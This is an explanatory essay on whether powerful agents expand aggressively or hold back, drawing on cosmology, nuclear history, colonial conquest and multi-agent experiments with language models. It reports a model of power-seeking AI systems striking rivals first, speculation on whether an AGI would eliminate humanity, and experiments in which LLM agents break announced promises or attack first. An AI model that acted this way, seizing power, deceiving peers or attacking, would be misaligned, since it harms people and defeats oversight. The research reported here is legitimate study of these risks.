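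How much this helps the locusts depends on what they gain by burning resources. If an agent could gain 30 percent more territory by burning a fifth of everything it took, it would end up with 0.8 × 1.3, or 1.04, times as much as before, so even a patient agent would burn that fifth. If the gain were only 20 percent, a patient agent would not, because it would end up with 0.96 times as much. Locusts have an advantage only where burning makes them faster but leaves them less to use. Even a small advantage in speed might matter over cosmic distances. At about half the speed of light, an agent that is 1 percent faster would be roughly 20 million years ahead after a billion light-years.

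Carlsmith lists several other ways copying could fail. An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't copy a rival that does both. An agent that has to protect fragile human bodies has a weakness that a machine does not. The winning strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which a good agent would want to avoid. Agents that don't mind if their successors have different values can save the effort of preventing it. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion. Agents that act without much thought may get ahead of those that stop to reflect.

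Carlsmith acknowledges that he chose locusts because their goal is exactly what the competition rewards. Some possible set of values probably has an advantage over good ones, but agents with the worst such values may never actually compete. The competition may also have no overall winner. In Carlsmith's example, a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses on land. Nahum and colleagues studied three kinds of bacteria, each of which outcompetes one of the others and loses to the third, and found that such loops can even favour restraint.

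Much also depends on whether a settled galaxy can defend itself. If defence has the advantage in space, whoever reaches a galaxy first can keep it and use it slowly. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the probability that defence has the advantage at about 80 percent, and therefore expects unrestrained locusts to destroy only about a fifth of the value of the future. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are in defence. Even if defence has the advantage, locusts could still reach unclaimed galaxies first.

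He tentatively thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, at least to keep locust-like agents from arising or growing strong. But this control also worries him, because it might mean limits on reproduction, technology or travel. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children for fear that one of them would overthrow him. A government strong enough to prevent locusts could also become a tyranny or stop all progress.

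### Does an early lead last?

Selection needs several competitors. If one agent became dominant early enough, its own choices would matter more than what competition favoured. A head start might lead to such dominance, but only under some kinds of growth.

Suppose two agents grow from the same size, both doubling every year, and one starts five years before the other. The first stays 32 times as large as the second. This lead becomes decisive if they are filling a finite space, because the first will hold 97 percent of the space when it runs out. If both doubled only every 25 years, the same five-year lead would give the first 53 percent. The importance of a lead therefore depends on how much the leader grows during it.

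If larger agents grow at a higher percentage rate, the gap widens even before the space is full. Suppose an agent twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. If the leader starts at 2 and its rival at 1, the rival will have reached only about 1.7 when the leader reaches 10. But a rival can catch up if it can copy the leader's discoveries, or if growth slows as agents get larger.

A leader might also use its head start to eliminate its rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this for advanced AI systems that seek power. The first system begins planning an attack as soon as it can, and the second begins preparing a defence as soon as it exists. The first prevails if

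attack time < lag + defence time.

The lag is how many days the second system is behind the first. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes about 6 days to prepare, the attack will almost certainly succeed. If the lag is 15 days, an attack takes about 30 days to prepare and a defence takes about 3, the second system has its defence ready after about 18 days, before the first can attack. With modest uncertainty about each of these times, the chance that one system ends up in control is about 0.3 percent.

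In this model, the defender has to be faster than the attacker just to make up for its late start. But the leader, by assumption, wants to attack, knows that it is first, and can permanently disable any rival that is not ready. A system that feared failure or punishment might wait instead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that small investments in computer security seem to help attackers more than defenders, while large investments may help defenders more, because a defender with enough resources can find and fix most of its weaknesses.

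They think humanity would probably be safer with several powerful AI systems than with one. If each system had a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single winner would probably not share them. In a large population, about a tenth would, and people might form alliances with others. But several systems would keep competing, which is how selection for greed begins. They acknowledge that people could become casualties if the systems were constantly at war.

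A dominant agent could hold back without any rival overtaking it. It would still have to control its own offshoots, because if it sent out colonies that could change and copy themselves, selection could start again among them.

### What the sky shows

If selection usually favoured rapid expansion, some civilizations might already have spread across many galaxies. In 2021 Hanson and three colleagues modelled such civilizations, which they call "grabby aliens". In their model, grabby aliens expand quickly, change how their territory looks, and prevent new civilizations from arising inside it.

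Hanson and his colleagues started by observing that humanity seems to have appeared early. Many stars will shine for trillions of years, but the universe is only about 14 billion years old. Life may have to pass through several very unlikely steps before it can produce a civilization. If there are six such steps, the chance of completing them all by a given time grows as the sixth power of that time, so a planet with twice as long has about 64 times the chance. Most civilizations should then arise in the distant future. Hanson and his colleagues suggest that this won't happen because grabby aliens will have taken the available space by then, so civilizations like ours can only appear early.

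Robin Hanson and his colleagues estimate that grabby aliens already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that humanity might meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. On this account, nobody has seen them because they travel so fast that they arrive soon after their light does. If a civilization set out from a billion light-years away at 90 percent of the speed of light, people on Earth would have only about 110 million years to see it coming (ignoring the expansion of the universe). At half the speed of light, they would have a billion years.

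The model assumes rapid expansion, so it can't show that selection produces it. Its starting point is also disputable, because it relies on treating humanity as a typical civilization of its kind. If most minds will belong to grabby civilizations, it is puzzling that ours don't. Carlsmith finds the reasoning too elaborate and prefers the simpler explanation that life is extremely rare.

Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum offered a different explanation in 2009, which they called the sustainability solution. The Fermi paradox depends on civilizations growing exponentially or nearly so. Haqq-Misra and Baum draw on human problems with sustainability to argue that such growth may be impossible to maintain across a galaxy. Civilizations that tried it may have collapsed, and those that survive may be growing slowly or not at all. On this account, selection favours restraint, as it did in Kerr's wells,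 where those that took the most ran out of hosts.

Their explanation works only if exceptions are very rare. If each civilization had a 1 percent chance of expanding successfully, the chance that none of 100 had done so would be about 37 percent. For 1,000 civilizations, it would be about 1 in 23,000. A general tendency towards restraint is therefore not enough to explain an empty galaxy unless few civilizations ever arose. If many did, something must have stopped nearly all of them from expanding.

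Astronomers can test for some kinds of expansion by looking for waste heat. A civilization that surrounded its star with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would block some of the starlight and give off extra infrared radiation. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues reported a search of about 100,000 galaxies. In none of them could a civilization be turning more than 85 percent of the starlight into the kind of waste heat they were looking for. Fifty galaxies gave off enough infrared to be consistent with a civilization converting more than 50 percent, but dust warmed by young stars can have the same effect.

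In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues reported seven candidates for partial Dyson spheres from a search of about 5 million stars in our Galaxy. Other astronomers soon found radio sources close to three of them, which suggests that the extra infrared light seen at those three stars comes from distant, dusty galaxies behind them.

These searches are good evidence against civilizations that use most of a nearby galaxy's light, but much weaker evidence against ones that use a thousandth of it. The table shows why we can't settle the rest from silence. It starts with four possibilities that seem equally likely and uses an invented probability of silence for each.

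| What is out there | Chance that we would see nothing | Probability after seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 100% | 35% |
| **Civilizations that hide** | 95% | 33% |
| **Civilizations that use little** | 90% | 31% |
| **Large, visible consumers nearby** | 1% | 0.3% |

Seeing nothing almost rules out the last possibility but hardly changes how likely the other three are relative to one another. More sensitive searches that also found nothing would have much the same effect. A civilization that uses little energy because it has enough gives off no more heat than one that uses little out of fear.

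Other discoveries could help distinguish between these explanations. If astronomers found simple life on many planets, it would be harder to believe that nobody is out there because life is rare. A deliberate radio broadcast from a civilization with a small energy supply would point to restraint without hiding, since a civilization afraid of being found would have kept quiet.

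## How often have the powerful held back?

Nobody has seen how a civilization around another star treats a weaker neighbour, but there have been many unequal encounters on Earth. The stronger side sometimes took nearly everything it could and sometimes much less. It might have held back because of its values, because fighting would have used too many resources, because it feared retaliation, because the weaker side was useful, or because it lacked the means to do more. Some of these reasons would disappear if the stronger side became stronger still, so it matters which ones applied.

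### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. It also had a large economic lead. Battle (2026) notes in *Atomic Cowboys* that the country came out of the Second World War relatively unscathed, while the Soviet Union faced a massive reconstruction. American officers expected the Soviet Union to have the bomb within a few years. A coming shift in power like this creates a commitment problem and gives the side about to lose its advantage a reason to attack first.

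Some influential people wanted a preventive war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces their reasoning to older theories of air power, which held that there was no complete defence against bombers, so the safest course was to destroy them before they took off. In a secret memo of 1948, Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly recommended a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, held that a country commits an act of war when it builds a force meant to destroy the United States, so destroying that force first would be self-defence.

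In December 1947, a board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll similarly proposed that the United States revise its definition of aggression so that its forces could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, agreed that President Truman should consider this and bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him. Some civilians also supported preventive war. In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, Perkins concludes from the record that the philosopher, later a famous campaigner against nuclear weapons, publicly supported a form of it after 1945.

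Preventive war never became official policy. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said the United States should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson then recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the Air Force removed him from his post. In a radio address on 1 September, Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators" (Truman Library, 1950). According to Time's *Background For War*, he quieted official discussion of the idea, but the public went on talking about it.

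The government's reasons appear in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret policy paper of April 1950. The paper predicted that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take most or all of Europe and Asia. A long war would follow and might cripple Western Europe. The paper also argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and "morally corrosive", and that it would be hard to build a decent international order afterwards. It allowed a first strike if a Soviet attack was already on its way or about to begin, so fear of an attack could still have led the United States to strike first.

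The practical objections were even stronger in the early years. Figures from the US Department of Energy show how few bombs the country had.

| Year | American bombs | What planners were doing |
|---|---|---|
| **1945** | 2 | The Joint Chiefs approve a report on using the bomb against industry and cities |
| **1946** | 9 | Officers draft the first plan for war with the Soviet Union, called Pincher |
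| **1947** | 13 | The Bikini board proposes a policy of striking first |
| **1948** | 50 | Ofstie recommends preventive war |
| **1949** | 170 | The Joint Chiefs study an attack on 70 Soviet cities |
| **1950** | 299 | *NSC 68* rejects preventive war |

Pincher also depended on forward air bases that didn't yet exist, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*. The 1949 study, known as the Harmon Report, estimated that bombing 70 cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but might also unite the Soviet people and make them more willing to fight. In Ou's terms, strike success was low, and a surviving Soviet army could retaliate against America's allies with tanks. American studies also predicted that the Soviet Union would avoid a major war for several years, so waiting looked fairly safe. For these reasons, even a president with no scruples could have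 decided not to attack.

But Truman did have scruples. In a 2025 book, the historian Alex Wellerstein argues that Truman detested nuclear weapons and hadn't fully understood what he was authorizing in 1945. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* reports that Truman ordered a stop to further atomic bombings the day after the attack on Nagasaki, citing the horror of killing so many people. He then resisted military demands for custody of the bombs. Lauder's *The Burden of the Bomb* quotes Wellerstein's conclusion that Truman wanted control of these weapons "to make sure they were not used again". Ross also points out that Truman authorized the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

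It is hard to separate Truman's values from his practical reasons, because both favoured waiting. The United States had only 50 bombs in 1948 and lost its monopoly in August 1949, so it was both heavily armed and unrivalled for about a year at most. This makes the four-year monopoly weaker evidence of restraint than its length suggests. The decision of 1950 is better evidence. *NSC 68* judged that the United States still had a marked atomic superiority and that the Soviet Union might become much more dangerous by 1954, but it rejected an attack and noted that the country was not prepared even to use its superiority as a threat.

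The United States held back, the Soviet Union caught up, and the two never fought a nuclear war. This is a counterexample to the claim that a capable agent must destroy a dangerous rival while it can. It doesn't prove that waiting was safer, since the two countries later came close to nuclear war. It also shows restraint only towards the Soviet Union, since Truman's government had already used the bomb to destroy two Japanese cities.

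### Fewer states die by conquest

Nobody keeps a list of all the wars that strong countries chose not to start, but the number of states that have died gives some indication of how often the powerful hold back. In her 2007 book *State Death*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. She found that 66 of the 207 states that had existed since 1816 had died, about 50 of them violently.

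Almost all the violent state deaths happened before the end of 1945, at a rate of roughly one every three years. Only a few states have died violently since then, although the earlier rate would have meant about 27 in the next 80 years, and there were many more states to conquer. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 but lost it within seven months.

Fazal gives much of the credit to a norm against conquest, a shared expectation that states won't take one another's territory by force. Other scholars stress that the United States enforced this norm, as when it led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Nuclear weapons also made large wars more dangerous, and trade gave countries a cheaper way to get resources than occupying the land that held them. These changes happened at about the same time, so we can't tell from the fall in state deaths how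 much each contributed.

The political scientist Dan Altman argues in *Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* that conquest has become smaller but has not disappeared. States still seize pieces of land, but they tend to choose places with few people and no soldiers, where the victim may decide not to fight. This suggests that fear of a destructive war explains part of the change, because small seizures should also have become rare if states had simply come to believe that conquest was wrong.

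The norm against conquest may now be weakening. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) warned that it might not survive Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In *Conquests Are Back*, Fazal (2025) thought it was already crumbling. The invasion was unusual because Russia tried to capture an entire country. But according to an extract in RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025), other powers may be more tempted to try conquest if Russia keeps even parts of Ukraine, especially if other countries recognize the transfer. In *Might Unmakes Right*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) are also concerned about President Trump's threats to back territorial claims with force, which they see as a challenge to a principle that dates from a 1928 treaty against war.

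No wave of state deaths has followed these threats so far. But if states hold back partly because they expect others to punish conquest, they may stop holding back once they no longer expect this, even if their values and weapons stay the same.

### Conquests and an extinction

The Norman conquest of England fits the dark forest idea more closely. In 1066 a few thousand Norman and allied troops defeated the English army at Hastings. Twenty years later King William's officials compiled Domesday Book, a survey of who held the land and what it was worth. By then the English held only about 5 percent of the land, and the Normans had also taken most of the high offices in the church.

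The Normans left most of the peasants where they were, because an estate was worth little without people to work it. But this did not protect them when William feared rebellion. In the winter of 1069–70 his army burned villages and food stores across northern England, and many people starved. Domesday Book still lists much of Yorkshire as waste. William thought these people and their property might help his enemies, so he destroyed them even though they could have made him richer.

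European countries took most of Africa even faster. They controlled about a tenth of the continent in 1870 and about nine-tenths by 1914, when only Ethiopia and Liberia were independent. They had held back earlier largely because they lacked the means, not because they were much less greedy. Malaria had killed so many Europeans that they could hardly hold the interior, but quinine, steamboats and machine guns then made conquest much easier.

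The colonial powers mostly avoided fighting one another. At a conference in Berlin in 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and they invited no African rulers. This was the kind of bargain that Fearon's model predicts, but it divided up land that belonged to people too weak to have a say in it. Rivalry also made the powers take more, because each government worried that any land it left alone would go to a competitor.

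The people of the Congo were useful to King Leopold II of Belgium, but this did not protect them. He ran the territory as his private colony, and his agents killed, mutilated and took hostages to force people to collect rubber. Historians disagree about how many people died, but it may have been millions. Moral objections did eventually limit the abuse, as an international campaign helped force Leopold to give up the colony in 1908. Ethiopia's military strength protected it more reliably. Its army defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896, and Italy didn't try to conquer it again for almost 40 years.

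Steller's sea cow had no such defence. This relative of the manatee grew to about eight metres and lived around the Commander Islands in the North Pacific. The naturalist Georg Steller described it in 1741, after a shipwreck stranded him there. Fur hunters then began stopping at the islands for meat, and by about 1768 they had killed every sea cow. One animal could feed a crew for weeks, but many escaped after being harpooned and died at sea. Nobody wanted the species to disappear, but it bred slowly and couldn't fight back, and because no one owned the animals, a passing crew gained nothing by leaving some for the next. As in the Congo, being useful to the stronger side made things worse, since the hunters came for the sea cows' meat.

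### Do unequal species usually leave each other alone?

Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues that cases like these are exceptions. In an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities that match or exceed a person's, he considers what a powerful AGI would do if its goals conflicted with ours. He thinks it would be unlikely to destroy or enslave humanity, because powerful agents with different goals usually settle into one of three other relationships.

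- **Mutualism:** Both sides gain from each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. Humans could wipe out bees, but we protect them because they pollinate our crops.
- **Avoidance:** Each side can hurt the other, but staying away is easier than fighting. A diver who meets jellyfish swims somewhere else. Criminal gangs often divide territory instead of fighting to the end, because a desperate enemy can do a lot of damage even when it is weak.
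- **Indifference:** The stronger side pays no attention to the weaker one. Most people never think about plankton.

Brennan-Marquez expects greater intelligence to create new opportunities for mutualism. The AI researcher Katja Grace points out that we don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them, although ants could do useful work in places too small for us. An AGI could talk to people, so if it wanted rare orchids, for instance, it might pay people to find them instead of building robots to do it.

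He is right that destruction is rare if we count pairs of species, but the result depends heavily on which species we include. Suppose a powerful species shares a planet with 10,000 others. Of these, 9,900 live in places it never uses, and they all survive. The other 100 live on land it wants, and it wipes out 60 of them without meaning to. It has then destroyed 0.6 percent of all the other species, but 60 percent of those on the land it wanted. People live on land and use energy and materials that an AGI built on Earth might want, so the second figure is more relevant to us.

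The Xerces blue butterfly was in this position. It lived on sand dunes in San Francisco and died out in the early 1940s, after the growing city had covered most of the dunes. Nobody had anything against the butterfly. Habitat loss of this kind is now the main way people endanger other species on land. In 2019 an international panel of scientists estimated that about a million species were at risk of extinction and ranked changes in land and sea use as the leading cause. Brennan-Marquez accepts that indifference can destroy species this way and that some AGI goals would ravage us, but he still treats indifference as mostly safe.

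Counting the species alive today also leaves out the ones we have destroyed, such as Steller's sea cow. And a species can survive after losing nearly everything. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that wild mammals make up only about 4 percent of the mass of all mammals on Earth, with people and their livestock making up the rest. Most wild mammal species still exist, so a count of surviving species would show little of what people have taken from them.

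Domesticated animals also show how differently the weaker side can fare under mutualism. Brennan-Marquez admits that an AGI might "farm" us, but he thinks this could leave people better off, as domestication seems to have done for pet cats. Chickens have done less well. They are among the most numerous birds on Earth because people eat them, but most live for only a few weeks in crowded sheds.

His most interesting argument is that greater capability shouldn't by itself make destruction more likely. New technology might make it easier for an AGI to eliminate us, but it would also make it easier to avoid us or work with us. This works if the AGI only wants to be rid of a nuisance. But if it also wants something that the weaker side has, making it easier to use force can change its decision, as this invented example shows.

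| | Before | After force and avoidance become ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| **Expense of avoiding the weaker side** | 20 | 2 |
| **Expense of eliminating it** | 100 | 10 |
| **Value of its resources** | 50 | 50 |
| **Net result of avoiding it** | −20 | −2 |
| **Net result of eliminating it** | −50 | +40 |

At first the stronger side does better by staying away. Once both options require only a tenth of the resources, it does better by eliminating its neighbour, because the neighbour's land is still worth as much as before. This is roughly what happened in Africa when conquest became easier.

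Brennan-Marquez could reply that an AGI might also find better sources of energy, so it would have less use for ours. If the value of the resources fell from 50 to 5, eliminating the weaker side would give −5 and avoiding it would again be better. So the outcome depends on whether other people's resources lose value as quickly as force becomes easier to use. They might not for an agent that always has a use for more resources.

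### Do old examples tell us about much greater power?

Some writers on AI doubt that any of these examples are relevant. They expect one faction eventually to win decisively, or the factions to reach a lasting bargain whose terms depend on force. Others answer that systems with many competitors can last a very long time. They most often cite plankton and the modern system of states, which is often dated to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. The sceptics reply that these competitors were nowhere near the limits of technology, and that many arrangements in history seemed stable until something suddenly overturned them.

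The example of states is less comforting than it sounds, because a system of many states can last while individual states disappear. The world has had many states throughout the past two centuries, but about half of those that existed in 1816 are gone. A world with many powerful AI systems could likewise stay divided for centuries while the weaker ones, or humanity, disappeared.

In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked why so many species of plankton live in the same water while competing for the same few nutrients. He suggested that conditions change too often for the best competitor to eliminate the others. If that is why they coexist, we can learn little from plankton about a future in which technology has stopped changing and one competitor has time to eliminate the rest.

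But if we ignore history because it comes from weaker agents, we have to ignore the conquests too. People who expect AI systems to seize power often point to Cortés, Pizarro and the colonization of Africa, but those conquerors were no closer to the limits of technology than the countries that held back. Both sides can also choose the examples that suit them. A list of famous conquests leaves out the strong countries that left their neighbours alone, just as a list of lasting systems leaves out the ones that collapsed.

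The nuclear monopoly is harder to dismiss, because in 1945 only the United States had the atomic bomb, the most advanced weapon in the world. But much of its restraint came from the limits of its power. It had few bombs at first, doubted that they would win a war against the Soviet Union, and had allies within reach of the Soviet army. A superintelligence that was certain to win and had nothing to lose in a war wouldn't have these reasons to hold back. It would still spare people if its values were against killing them, or if they were more useful to it alive.

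## What do AI agents do when resources are scarce?

Researchers can test AI agents directly by giving a group of them scarce resources to share. Most of these experiments show misjudgement or poor coordination, and only a few show anything like deliberate hoarding, which means taking or keeping resources so that others can't have them. A group can use up a supply even if none of its members is greedy, for example because they misjudge how fast it regrows or all ask for it at once.

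### Apples and fish

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to train pairs of simple agents to gather apples on a small map. Each apple brought a reward of 1. An agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed its rival from the game for a while. Firing earned no reward, so its only use was to leave the shooter alone with the apples.

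After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples regrew slowly and a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less if apples were plentiful. Far-sighted agents learned to fight more readily than short-sighted ones, because a hit benefits the shooter only later, when it can gather undisturbed. But where apples regrew faster than one agent could pick them, even far-sighted agents had no reason to fight. This is fairly good evidence that agents can learn aggression from scarcity, since nobody told them to be aggressive, although the designers did give them a weapon.

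Agents with larger neural networks fought more in this game. In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents earned more by catching prey together, and larger networks made them cooperate more. Leibo and colleagues explain that larger networks helped agents learn the harder skill in each game. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone.

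More recent experiments mostly use language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a model share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and talk about it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. The five agents can take 10 tons each month indefinitely. If they each try to take 12 tons a month, they empty the lake in the third month.

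The researchers ran each of 15 models five times on the lake problem and on two similar ones, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource for a full year in 53 percent of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47 percent and GPT-4 Turbo at 40 percent. At least eight models never succeeded. Several of the weaker models used up the whole resource in the first month. Each of their agents got 20 units, but taking 10 a month would have given it 120 over the year.

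Piatti and colleagues blame most of these failures on the models' inability to work out how their catches would affect the stock later. They found that groups lasted significantly longer when given a one-line hint. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reproduces the hint, which names an amount and warns that the stock will shrink next month if everyone takes more. The improvement suggests that many agents had miscalculated, though the hint may also have made them think about fairness.

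Adding a greedy agent on purpose did make things worse. The researchers let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then introduced a newcomer told to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 percent. In at least one run, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

### Do newer models do better?

The models in the 2024 study are now badly out of date. Groups of newer models can still fail to manage a shared resource, but researchers have changed the task so much that their results don't show how current models would score on the original one. *Theory of Scene* (2026), for example, removes the conversations and the hint, which makes cooperation harder.

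*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) instead lets the five agents make laws to fine excessive catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. In the harshest setting, the lake can't feed all five. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, some of which removed members, but then rejected those laws in a vote. Extra reasoning helped somewhat, as did a treasury that started with some resources. The agents voiced ethical concern throughout and sometimes sacrificed themselves, so greed is a poor explanation for these failures.

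Conversation also helps less if agents don't keep their promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models announced what they would do and then often did something else. In one game, three agents shared a lake that could sustain a total catch of 9 fish. One Claude agent announced that it would catch none and caught 5, reasoning that the lake could sustain it. Another announced 2 and caught none, citing the risk that the lake would collapse. Because agents sometimes break a promise by taking less, the number of broken promises doesn't measure how often they were greedy.

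Better reasoning doesn't reliably make models more cooperative either. In a public-goods game, players pay into a pot that grows before they divide it equally. If five players share a pot that doubles, each coin paid in returns 0.4 coins to every player, so the group gains but the player who paid loses 0.6. In 2025 Piedrahita and colleagues tested a version in which players could also pay to punish those who gave too little. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, avoided punishing others, contributed less than other models, and ended up with less, both individually and as a group.

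*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites other experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they had nothing to lose by coordinating. These failures are compatible with the GovSim results, in which the strongest models lasted longest. An agent that thinks ahead when fishing a shared lake can see that a collapse of the fish stock will hurt it too, while in a public-goods game it can see that each coin it contributes leaves it worse off, unless contributing now makes others more generous later.

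### Overload without greed

Agents can also overload a system when none of them can keep anything. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied a game in which each agent either asks for one unit of a resource, which it cannot store, or holds back. If the requests fit within the capacity, agents that asked gain a point and those that held back lose one. If there are too many requests, the payoffs are reversed. Agents get no extra reward for hurting others.

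Johnson used seven agents and gave the system a capacity of one to six units. The agents ran on language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, which are tiny by current standards. He chose small models because cars, drones and medical devices might run them without an internet connection. For each simulated setting, he ran 500 rounds from each of 20 random starting points.

The agents don't discuss the problem or even know the capacity. Each model sees how many agents asked in recent rounds and gives a probability for each possible number in the next round. A separate program, which does know the capacity, adds up the probabilities to get f, the model's forecast that the next round's requests will fit. The agent then asks with probability

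pf + (1 − p)(1 − f),

where p is its tendency to follow the forecast. If f is 0.8, an agent with p = 1 asks 80 percent of the time, and one with p = 0 does the opposite and asks 20 percent of the time.

Johnson could vary four things separately. He calls them nature (whether the agents use different models), nurture (whether they adjust p as they win and lose), culture (whether they form groups with similar values of p) and resources (the capacity). The table compares five populations.

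| Population | Overload when capacity is scarce | Overload when capacity is plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical agents that ask at random** | Lowest | Higher than in the last two rows |
| **Identical models that learn** | Highest | Higher than in the last two rows |
| **Different models that don't learn** | Fairly low | Higher than in the last two rows |
| **Different models that learn** | High | Close to zero, usually the lowest |
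| **Different models that learn and form groups** | High, but lower than without groups | Close to zero, usually slightly higher than without groups |

The better design changes when capacity is about half the number of agents, and Johnson found the same dividing line with 11 and 15 agents. He would give seven cars identical, simple software if they share two charging points, but a mix of models that learn if they share five.

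Whether capacity is sufficient depends on how the agents group together. Seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. If one group always asks when the other holds back, each round has three requests, or four if the lone agent also asks. These requests never exceed a capacity of four but always exceed a capacity of two.

According to Johnson, groups reduce overload under scarcity because they limit how many agents move together. The swings in demand grow with the square of each group's size, so groups of three, three and one give 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, compared with 49 for a single group of seven. In the runs with 15 agents, grouping cut overload by about 12 percentage points when capacity was 40 percent of the population, but raised it by about 9 points when capacity was 67 percent. Smaller swings can't fully explain the reduction, because they prevent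 overload only if average demand is low enough. With one unit for seven agents, the population with groups still overloaded the system in 91.5 percent of rounds.

Johnson mostly compared populations that differ in variety, learning and grouping, although the study's title suggests that smarter agents do worse. The agents that ask at random also have an important advantage, which may explain much of their success under scarcity: their designer sets their request rate to match the capacity. If seven agents compete for a single unit and each asks one time in seven, they overload the system in only about 26 percent of rounds.

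Johnson also reports that some agents do well while the system fails. When there was only one unit, agents in the grouped population that tended to follow their model's forecast won in 84 percent of rounds. But at least nine-tenths of those wins came from holding back, because that is the only way an agent can win an overloaded round.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tried a similar game with commercial models, in 43 runs with three or four agents each. When four agents shared two units, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds, and smaller ones did so in 53.8 percent. Agents deciding by coin toss would have done so in about 31 percent. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that model size may not explain the difference between larger and smaller models, because the runs also differed in other ways.

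The agents' instructions had a larger effect. With three agents and one unit, groups that the researchers described as cautious caused overload in 25 percent of rounds, while groups described as optimistic did so in 89 percent. Three agents in the study asked for the resource in every round and never got any, though an observer who counted only requests might think they were taking a lot.

### Attack or wait?

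The dark forest idea is about attacking others as well as taking resources. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of the same language model play a game in which each agent either attacks or does nothing. The game ends as soon as any agent attacks. The payoffs rank in the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of grabbing. He ran 20 games with each of four models under each of four sets of rules, or 320 games in all. The table shows how many ended in an attack.

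| | Two agents, unknown length | Three agents, unknown length | Two agents, ten periods announced | Two agents who can send messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| **Gemini** | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| **Sonnet** | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| **All four** | 65% | 81% | 100% | 42.5% |

Under the basic rules, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first period, before either agent had done anything to alarm the other. Every game had a limit of ten periods, but the agents knew this under only one set of rules. Under those rules, every game ended in an attack. An agent that knows which period is the last has no reason not to attack in it. If both agents expect an attack in the last period, they have no reason not to attack in the period before, and so on back to the first.

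Some of the increase with three agents is expected, because one attack ends the game and a third agent adds another chance of an attack. If each GPT-5 Mini agent attacked half the time regardless of the number of players, 75 percent of games with two agents would end in an attack and 87.5 percent of games with three. The observed figure for three agents was 95 percent, which suggests that the third agent also made the others more aggressive. The evidence is clearer for Sonnet, which in games of unknown length never attacked when it had one rival but sometimes did when it had two.

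Messages reduced attacks even though nothing forced the agents to do what they said. In one game, a GPT-5 agent proposed that each side give one period's warning before attacking. In another, a GPT-5 agent replied to a peaceful proposal by announcing that it was attacking. Strangers in a dark forest would have less reason to trust such messages than two copies of the same model would.

GPT-5 nearly always attacked under the basic rules and Sonnet never did, a difference the rules alone can't explain. Chupilkin told the models how to rank the outcomes, but not how much each was worth or whether the benefits of peace added up over time. If peace brings 3 in every period and a successful attack brings 5 once, two peaceful periods are worth more than an attack. If only the final result counts, attacking is better whatever the other side does. So the models may have differed in how they interpreted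 the game as much as in their strategy.

*What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2024) came closer to Liu's setting. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 direct imaginary civilizations that could hide, fight or cooperate, and assigned each a pacifist, militarist or isolationist outlook. Militarist civilizations attacked weaker neighbours, as the researchers had programmed them to do. Jin and colleagues take these attacks as support for Stephen Hawking's warning against broadcasting to aliens, but programmed attacks are not evidence of whether a civilization would choose to attack.

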